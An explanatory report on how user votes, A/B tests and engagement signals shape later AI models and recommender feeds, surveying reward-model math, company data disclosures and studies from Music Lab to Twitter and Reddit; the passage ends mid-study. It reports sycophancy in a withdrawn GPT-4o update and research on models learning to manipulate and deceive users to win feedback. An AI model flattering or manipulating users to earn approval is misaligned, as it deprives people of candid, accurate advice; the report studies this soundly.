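# Popularity selection in product feedback as a hidden training signal

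## How users' clicks reach the next model

Product feedback is any record of how people respond to a product already in use. People give explicit feedback on purpose, as when they click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer or pick one generated picture out of four. Feedback is implicit when the company infers whether people were satisfied from what they did, such as asking the chatbot to try again, giving up halfway through a chat, or coming back the next morning.

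Companies that build AI systems record both kinds of feedback and use some of it to train later models. Outputs that more users favoured in the moment then become more likely in the next model. This process can be called popularity selection, and it affected recommender systems on video and shopping sites well before it affected chatbots. The worry is that a vote takes only a second, and people often vote before they can know whether the advice was good.

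### Training and the reward model

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, developers split a very large body of writing into short chunks called tokens and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Anthropic's *Model training notice* compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. For image models, developers commonly add noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it, so that the finished model can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a caption. Both kinds of model learn to imitate their data, and nothing at this stage marks one fluent answer as better than another.

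Users' clicks reach the next model during post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and developers rate them with reward signals and update the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. They use several signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

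People cannot rate every response by hand, so developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people would favour it. The usual raw material is comparisons, in which someone looks at two responses and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$, then

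$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The chance that somebody picks $A$ depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $A$ leads by one point, and 95% when $A$ leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the picks people made as probable as possible. The formula has no term for why somebody picked $A$, so accuracy, tone, length and layout are all combined into a single score.

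During reinforcement learning, developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the new model close to the old one. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Developers can train image models the same way, using a reward model that scores pictures. Best-of-N sampling saves training compute by leaving the generating model unchanged. The model produces N candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

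Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings fit this scheme awkwardly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies mostly get a rating on a single answer, with no second answer to the same prompt to compare it with. Developers can still train on these ratings. The paper's experiments use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that works from unpaired good and bad labels, and a developer can also train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. This feedback appeals to companies because users, unlike paid labellers, provide it for free, and because pleasing users is good for business.

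### Four routes from product to model

The simplest route is to use votes as a filter. The company fine-tunes the next model on the conversations that users rated well and discards the ones they rated badly. This needs no reward model, since the votes only determine which conversations the model learns to imitate.

Developers can also use votes as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy, or telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A reward generally changes a model more than a filter does, because the model keeps generating new answers during training and is adjusted towards those that score highest, which may include kinds of answer that no user ever voted on.

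A/B tests select between whole models. The company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests. Another common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a set number of days. The clicks don't have to enter any training data, so a company could truthfully say that it does not train on them while still using them to select successive models. A choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information, but the tests recur (OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year), and each choice keeps all of the winning version's behaviors, including ones nobody measured.

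The last route is through the outputs themselves. People save, post and reuse the generated text and pictures they like, and the rest disappears, so developers collect what people kept when they next gather training data. Over several generations, such retraining can make models' outputs less varied. Companies also feed outputs back deliberately, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in detail. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT turned out to favour metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The creatures became more frequent in the model's outputs, some of those outputs went into the fine-tuning data, and the habit spread to answers where nobody had asked for the personality. This is good evidence that outputs carry a quirk from one model to the next. It doesn't show that popularity introduced the quirk, because the reward was for a style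 that OpenAI had chosen and had nothing directly to do with users' votes.

### A small example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Half get an agreeable answer that praises the plan, and half get a candid one that politely points out the flaw. If 2% of each group votes, each kind of answer gets 100 votes. The agreeable answers get 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while the candid ones get 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down.

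If the company filters the answers by votes, it keeps 150, of which 90 are agreeable. A model that imitates this set faithfully goes from 50% agreeable answers to 60%. If voters keep the same habits, the share rises to 69% after the next round and 77% after the one following.

Suppose the company instead trains a reward model in which a score of $r$ means a thumbs-up probability of $1/(1+e^{-r})$. The agreeable answer scores $\ln(90/10) \approx 2.20$ and the candid one $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. With a lead of 1.79 points, the agreeable answer should win 86% of head-to-head comparisons by the Bradley-Terry formula. Under reinforcement learning with the penalty above, the optimal new model multiplies the old odds between the two answers by $e^{1.79/\beta}$. The even split becomes 86% agreeable with $\beta = 1$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.5$.

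Most of the people who voted on the candid answers liked them. Nobody chose flattery over candour, because nobody saw both kinds of answer. The other 9,800 people didn't vote, so their reactions aren't counted, and they may well include the ones who fixed the plan.

The reward model is trained only on the text of each response and the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The data don't record what happened later, such as whether a business failed. Across thousands of votes on plans, poems and cover letters, the subject changes but the warm opening recurs, so warmth is the easiest way to predict a thumbs-up. The reward model therefore learns largely to reward a warm tone, and it will do so on other subjects too, such as tax law.

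Votes are rarely the only reward, though. Suppose the company's main reward puts the candid answer ahead of the agreeable one by one point. If the company adds the vote reward at half weight, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.10. At full weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.79. The same votes from the same users can therefore produce a candid model or an agreeable one, and an outsider would need to know the weight to predict which.

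### What the companies disclose

The signal is hidden only in a fairly mild sense. The companies state on public help pages that feedback may be used in training. But the thumb button looks like a way to comment on one answer, and probably few of the people who click it have read those pages or know how their click may be used. The companies also don't disclose there how much weight a click carries.

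According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. If individuals who have opted out click thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around that vote. The company's formal filings give less detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a document for the EU's AI Act, has no entry for votes. In it, the company ticked "yes" for interactions with its other products and "no" for interactions with the model itself, presumably because GPT-5.2 had no users before its release.

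Anthropic makes the same exception for feedback. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that from September 25, 2025 the company could train on consumer chats unless users opted out, whereas before they had to opt in. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes this as users choosing to allow it. Whether the setting is on or off, when a user clicks a thumb, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. The training notice lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its data sources, and it describes human reviewers who judge responses on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic does not say whether a user's thumb rating ever serves as a reward alongside those judgements.

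When a user's Keep Activity setting is on, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to train generative models on the user's activity, including feedback and product usage. When the setting is off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. In that case, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them, and may use all of this data to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, states that post-training used "human-preference data" but does not specify whether the data came from paid raters or users.

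Meta says that it adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis, and that the labels on its data might include human ratings. Its *Privacy Policy* (effective December 16, 2025) permits it to use those interactions "and related metadata" to develop its AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, interprets the interactions as including feedback given to the AI. For chats in which a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta says explicitly that it may use people's feedback to improve that AI. Publications by Meta's researchers describe training on users' heart reactions.

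None of the four companies says in these documents how much a vote counts. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes a similar lack of detail in the disclosures that California has required since January 2026, where OpenAI and Anthropic name only general categories of data. A company could fairly answer that the weights change with every update and that publishing them would help people game the system. It could still say whether votes act as a filter or as a reward, or whether it treats a regenerated reply as a complaint, without revealing much.

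### Reflective endorsement

Judging whether votes make a model worse requires a standard for how it should behave. This report uses reflective endorsement, which is approval that a person would still give after time, more information and thought about their own values.

The idea owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which separates first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and wishes that the desire to abstain would win. Frankfurt contrasted the addict with a "wanton", a creature that does not care which of its desires moves it. On a smaller scale, somebody who shows a chatbot a business plan can, like the addict, enjoy the praise while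 wishing to be a person who would rather hear about the flaw, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment.

Philosophers have questioned why Frankfurt gives second-order desires final authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so one could ask for a third-order desire to support it, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series stops where a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly. Reflective endorsement avoids some of this problem because it depends on time and information as well as on the ordering of desires, but part of the problem remains, because somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough. Reflective endorsement is also not an argument for harsh answers. A gentle answer can pass the test, since a person in mourning may look back a year later and be glad that the chatbot was gentle.

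Later regret is the most direct evidence that a model has drifted from this standard. Researchers can measure it by asking users, weeks after they voted, whether they would vote the same way again. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback misleads, since an answer's harm may appear only long after the click. But regret is also a distorted measure, because people sometimes blame good advice when it turns out badly, and users who have left are hard to reach.

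A conflict between quick votes and considered judgements is cleaner evidence, because both concern the same outputs. Researchers can collect quick votes on pairs of answers, then ask similar people to judge the same pairs with the relevant facts and time to think. If the votes favour the agreeable answers and the considered judgements favour the candid ones, training on the votes pushes the model to be agreeable when it should be candid. The method's main weakness is that whoever chooses the facts can bias the considered judgements.

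The remaining kind of evidence is a measured change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later it found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and that the personality's reward scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in its audit. This is about as strong as evidence linking a habit to a reward gets, but it does not show whether users would endorse the habit. OpenAI remarks that the goblins are delightful or annoying depending on whom one asks. A measured change therefore counts as drift only alongside evidence of users' regret or considered judgement. Showing that votes in particular caused the change would require training the same model with and without the vote signal and comparing the two, which only the company can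 do for a commercial model.

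## Recommender systems: what ranking by popularity and engagement did

Recommender systems are software that decides which songs, products or posts a person sees first. Researchers have compared these systems with and without a popularity signal since at least 2006. They have also switched recommendations on for some shoppers and off for others, and done the same with social media feeds. This makes recommender systems the oldest and best-measured case of popularity selection.

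A recommender gives each item a score and shows the highest-scoring items first. Users click on some of what they see, and developers add those clicks to the training data and retrain the system, sometimes every day. The simplest recommenders score items by how many people have already chosen them, so everyone gets the same list. Collaborative filtering, the usual method on shopping sites, recommends what people with similar histories viewed or bought. Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, including replying to it and lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

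People can only click on what they see, though, and they mostly look near the top. A click therefore depends partly on the user's taste and partly on where the system put the item, and the data don't separate the two. If two equally good songs start in first and fortieth place, the first collects more clicks, and the retrained system treats the extra clicks as evidence that it is better.

### One market, eight histories

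*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) gave clear evidence that popularity builds on itself, even without machine learning. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

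Visitors in the first group couldn't see anybody else's choices, so a song's share of their downloads was a fair measure of how good people thought it was. With eight worlds, the researchers could run the same market eight times, which nobody can do with the real music business.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and visitors who could see the download counts got the most popular songs at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and they were more unequal with the column than with the grid. The winners also varied more from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

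Popularity therefore partly reflected quality, but it also depended a good deal on which visitors happened to arrive early. The column experiment can't show whether visitors trusted the counts or just clicked on whatever was at the top. This hardly matters for a recommender, because either habit is enough to keep a leading item in the lead.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the effect didn't hold for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. That is mildly reassuring, although outstanding items need the least help.

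### Training on clicks that the system shaped

Music Lab's ranking was a simple count. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour that it has already influenced. They created 100 artificial users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Each user then picked one item they hadn't yet tried, according to the rule

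$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \; \left( n_i^{-0.8} \cdot P_i \right)$$

where $n_i$ is the item's place in the list and $P_i$ is how much the user expects to like it. Under this rule the user takes the tenth item over the first only when they expect to like it more than 6.3 times as much, because $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$.

The researchers compared four recommendation methods, including ranking by popularity and a form of collaborative filtering, with a random list and an ideal list based on users' true tastes. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and observed the results for 50 more. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and again in each of the next 90. To measure homogenisation, they matched each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

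When the system was trained only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted back. With repeated training, every method except the random list made them more alike than the ideal list did. This gap grew with each round, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Popularity ranking had the strongest effect across the whole population. Users who benefited least from the system also tended to be those whose choices had converged most with another user's, as one would expect if the system served unusual tastes badly.

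The simulation included no real people, and one of its assumptions probably makes recommenders look worse than they are. The simulated users knew, on average, about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, so recommendations could add almost nothing to what they knew. Real people looking through fifty million songs know far less. Still, the simulation isolates the mistake of treating prompted clicks as if they were unprompted. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data to account for what the system had shown, and users became better off and less alike.

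### Variety for each person and variety for everybody

"Less variety" can mean that each person's choices get narrower, or that different people's choices converge. Either can happen without the other, and the field studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, looked at individuals. They had the listening histories of more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. Spotify represents each song as a point in a 40-dimensional space, which it builds from some 850 million playlists so that songs people put together lie close to each other. The researchers scored each listener $u$ by

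$$GS(u) = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j} \sum_j w_j \cos(\vec{s}_j, \vec{\mu}_u)$$

where $\vec{s}_j$ is a song's position, $w_j$ is how often the listener played it, and $\vec{\mu}_u$ is the average position of everything they played. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and falls as they separate. A score near 1 belongs to a "specialist", who plays similar songs, and a low score to a "generalist".

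For the vast majority of users, the songs that Spotify picked were less varied than the ones they found for themselves. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also shifted from Spotify's selections to their own playlists. Anderson and colleagues call the link an association, and neither finding establishes that recommendations narrow people's taste. People who want more of the same may turn to a recommender for that reason, and the study's "programmed" category included playlists by human editors as well as algorithmic ones.

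They also found that, among the least active subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above Spotify's average, while generalists left at a rate only 5 points above it. This association may exist because variety keeps people subscribed, or because keen music lovers are both more adventurous and more loyal.

The study's randomised part lasted one week and covered 540,000 users of the free service, who were listening to playlists such as "All Out 80s". Ranking songs by their similarity to what a user had already played, instead of by overall popularity, raised the number of songs played by 26% for specialists and 10% for generalists. Skips also rose, but by less. A company choosing between the two rankings on a one-week A/B test would therefore pick similarity. The test would be too short to show whether ranking by similarity narrowed people's listening and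 drove some of them away a year later.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, measured both kinds of variety in one experiment. For two weeks in August 2013, the Canadian website of a large North American retailer randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to see no recommendations, products that other people had viewed, or products that other people had bought. Both types of recommendation made sales more concentrated. Purchase-based recommendations raised the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6% and the top five's combined share from 10.0% to 14.5%.

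Yet individual shoppers didn't clearly buy a narrower range of products, and for films they bought a wider one. Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* had predicted in 2009 that recommenders could introduce each person to new products and still send everyone to the same ones. In an invented example, four people buy two films each, and one buys only horror, one only war films, one only westerns and one only musicals. A recommender then persuades each of them to swap one film for a comedy. Each person now buys from two genres instead of one, but comedy makes up half of all sales, when previously no genre made up more than a quarter.

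Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment bought 5% more items. Niche products sold more copies than they did without the panel, even though they lost market share to popular ones. The experiment provides little evidence about the variety of each person's purchases, because most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks.

There is also evidence against convergence. People who join a streaming service hear more music, so their listening overlaps more by chance. After adjusting for this, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike. But this measures the effect of the whole service, including search and a huge catalogue, so it is weak evidence about the recommender in particular. Overall, it seems likely that ranking by other people's choices tends to concentrate a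 market, while access to a large catalogue tends to do the opposite.

### What Twitter showed and what users said they wanted

A second worry, besides variety, is that clicks lead a system away from what people would endorse. The most direct evidence on this is the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed before they could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order, so the study could compare the two sets of tweets for each person.

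The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied in the chronological feed).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
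| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm picked, and it left them a little happier as well as angrier. But the political tweets it picked were angrier and more hostile, and users said they wanted fewer tweets like them. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would have counted all of this as success.

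The researchers then tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted to see. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes, I want to see tweets like this", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new feed from the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side, so this side effect may be avoidable.

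The contrast between impulsive clicks and considered survey answers is too simple. Milli and colleagues cite earlier work on Facebook in which engagement ranking favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. They found the opposite for political groups. Some people seem to want to hear from their own side even when they stop to think about it. Survey answers also fall well short of reflective endorsement, because participants gave them within minutes and learned nothing new before answering.

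The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and twenty tweets is a very small pool to build a feed from. Readers with strong views may also misjudge how angry a tweet is, but the researchers got similar results when they had GPT-4 label the same tweets.

### Why longer sessions can mean less satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users, and not about the advertising money it earns when they stay longer. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have more safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

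In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control. System 2's preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 still favors continuing with probability $q$. While it does, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, against a value $W$ for whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$, an item triggers system 1, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. The probability $p$ is called the content's "moreishness".

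A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 enjoys $1/(1-q)$ items on average, gaining $\bar{v}-W$ from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to grip system 1. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ in lost time. The expected length of the session and its expected net value to the user are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

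Users in the model can foresee the second phase. If the net value would be negative, they never open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Take $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), the user looks at 10 items and gains 5. At $p = 0.5$, the session grows to 11 items and the gain falls to 4. At $p = 0.8$, the user looks at 14 items and gains 1, and at $p = 5/6$, the user looks at 15 items and gains nothing. If $p$ rises further, the user quits altogether. So a platform that adjusts only moreishness and tracks only session length will settle at the point where its users gain nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for such a platform whatever the starting values.

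Suppose the platform had instead found content that held system 2's interest for longer, with $p = 0$ and $q = 14/15$. Sessions would again grow from 10 items to 15, but the user's gain would rise from 5 to 7.5. The platform couldn't tell this case from the last one by session length alone. Retention wouldn't help much either, because users in the model keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything, and then leave all at once.

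More moreish content can also be better. In one case in the paper, $\bar{v}$ rises along with $p$, and engagement and value can increase together up to a point before they diverge. The argument is about what a platform can infer, and it doesn't establish how much online content resembles chips. The Twitter audit suggests that political tweets resemble them, though tweets in general mostly don't.

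The model also inherits a problem from Frankfurt's account of desire, since it assumes without argument that the forward-looking self is the one that counts. It may also understate the harm platforms can do, because its users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. People who overestimate that could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off than if they never used it.

### Whether the feeds changed anyone's mind

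The large experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign, published in 2023, mostly did not find that engagement ranking made people angrier about politics, even if it showed them angrier political posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including their dislike of the other party and their belief in false claims.

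*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested a chronological feed on some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more untrustworthy content, which suggests that the normal algorithm had been filtering some of it out. The study found no significant effect on how much they disliked the other party up to three months after it started.

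These careful experiments with large samples are strong evidence against the claim that a few months without the algorithm would calm people down. They are weaker evidence about what the algorithm had already done, because it had shaped participants' feeds before the study began. Milli and colleagues add that everyone else stayed on the normal feed, so people still had a strong incentive to write posts the algorithm rewarded.

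A newer experiment on X (formerly Twitter) bears on the first of these gaps. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. Users switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions. According to figures quoted from the paper, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

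The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A chronological feed then shows posts from those accounts in order of time. If Facebook works similarly, the 2020 experiments switched off the algorithm after it had already had most of its effect, but this is a guess. The effects on X were also limited, as Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with. The conservative direction of the effects may also reflect X in 2023 more than engagement ranking in general.

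Other recent experiments changed the ranking instead of turning it off. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the results together made audiences more polarised. It also describes field experiments in which researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds, and dislike of the other party rose or fell accordingly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users around the 2024 election. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes one of them as replacing political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find interesting. Polarisation fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

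Ranking probably shifts attitudes a little, and more when people are first exposed to it than when they stop being exposed. The evidence that ranking changes what people see is much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they think.

### From choosing items to making them

The feedback loop is almost the same for generative models. Chatbot users can only vote on answers the chatbot gave, just as shoppers can only click on products the site displayed, so a kind of answer that the model never produces can't win any votes. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also applies to chatbots. A company that judges a chatbot by the length of its conversations can't distinguish users who are making progress from users who find it hard to stop.

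The comparison with Music Lab needs more care, because its visitors copied each other, whereas someone who clicks a thumbs-up in ChatGPT can't see how anybody else voted. Private votes are closer to Music Lab's group without download counts, which gave the fairer picture of quality. Early luck can still build on itself, but only through retraining, when a style that happened to win votes becomes more common and so has more chances to win them again. Where people can see which outputs others liked, as in a public gallery of generated pictures, they can copy each other again.

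The largest difference between a recommender and a generative model is that a recommender chooses among things that already exist. A song it ranks fortieth is still in the catalogue, and anybody can search for it. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, ten new items arrived every round regardless of what the recommender had done. A generative model has no such outside supply. The probabilities of all its possible answers to a question add up to one, so training that makes agreeable answers more likely must make some other answers less likely, and a user can't scroll down to find them. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a platform's control over content to that of a host who could bioengineer chips, and admitted that this stretched the metaphor. The comparison fits more closely for a company that trains a model on its users' reactions, because the training changes the content itself.

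Recommenders change what gets made, but slowly and through other people. Chaney and colleagues mention that Amazon and Netflix were producing shows based on data about what their customers watched, and people who post on social media learn what the ranking rewards. But writers and musicians also have their own reasons for what they make, and some will keep making unpopular work for years. Nothing in a model's training resists popularity in this way unless its developers add it, for example by rewarding accuracy alongside votes.

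A collaborative filter also keeps a separate record for each customer, so a horror fan keeps getting horror films no matter how many people prefer comedies. A chatbot's users mostly share one set of trained weights, so whatever most voters like becomes the default for everyone. In that respect, a generator trained on pooled votes most resembles plain popularity ranking, which made the simulated users more alike than any other method did.

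Users of a generative model can tell it to be blunt, while the people in the Twitter audit could choose whom to follow but couldn't ask the feed for calmer tweets. This option helps users who already suspect that the model's default is too kind to them, but it helps much less when someone believes the model's praise of their business plan.

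## Public votes on text: Reddit, Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena

Before ChatGPT existed, developers were already training language models on votes from Reddit, a forum where users vote posts and comments up or down, and Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites with similar voting. Voters on both can see an item's score so far. Since 2023 developers have also had votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can't see anyone else's choice. Comparing the sites helps to distinguish voters' own preferences from the influence of earlier votes.

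### Reddit votes as a filter

To train GPT-2, OpenAI needed a very large amount of readable text. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was big enough, but much of it was unintelligible, and paying people to sort it would have been expensive. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI instead kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's word for net votes. This produced 45 million links. After OpenAI removed duplicates, Wikipedia and some low-quality material, just over 8 million documents remained, or 40 GB of text, which it named WebText.

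"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, treats a score of at least 3 karma as a rough sign that other Reddit users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This is a low bar, since a Reddit post starts with a score of one and needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach it. Further votes made no difference, because a page with 3 karma and a page with 30,000 each went into the dataset once.

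*WebText Background*, from OpenWebText2, a public project to rebuild the WebText dataset, describes Reddit's voting as "decentralized curation". But Reddit's users, who did the curating, are disproportionately male and from rich English-speaking countries. The pages they never thought to share probably shaped WebText more than the pages they voted down.

### How a vote count becomes a training pair

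A reward model needs comparisons, and vote counts can supply millions of them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained Anthropic's early preference models on public votes first, and then on much smaller sets of comparisons made for particular tasks. They gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + a$$

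where $u$ is the number of upvotes, and $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 if not. Answers with a negative count got −1. The researchers then drew two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one "better".

Suppose a question has three answers. The first has 30 upvotes, the second has 12 and was accepted by the asker, and the third has 2. Their scores are 5, 5 and 2. The first two tie, so they are never paired with each other, but each can be paired with the third as the better answer. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 upvote to 3 raises the score as much as going from 100 to 200, and acceptance by the asker adds about as much as doubling the upvotes.

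This produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the researchers compared two comments in the same place in a discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes "better". The pre-training helped models above about a billion parameters learn from small datasets, even for tasks that had little to do with either site. It helped more when the researchers simply labelled one item in each pair good and the other bad than when the model learned a full ranking. With 500 task-specific pairs, the simpler labels raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with rankings. Askell and colleagues suspect that models often had to unlearn the voters' ranking before they could learn the one the task required.

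These scores are not adjusted for when an answer was posted. A comment posted at nine in the morning has more time to collect votes than one posted at noon. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit, corrects for this by including a pair only when the later comment has the higher score. If the noon comment has 60 points and the morning one has 40, the dataset includes the pair and labels the noon comment as preferred. If the scores are reversed, the pair is left out, since the morning comment may have won only because more people saw it.

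A model trained on these pairs picked the preferred comment 72–73% of the time. The dataset's documentation warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, because most comments cite no sources.

### What one random upvote did

The timing rule deals with a comment's head start, but not with the influence of its visible score on later voters. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured that influence in a 2013 study in *Science*. Their experiment ran for five months on a Reddit-like news site that they couldn't name for legal reasons. They randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an early upvote, an early downvote or no vote.

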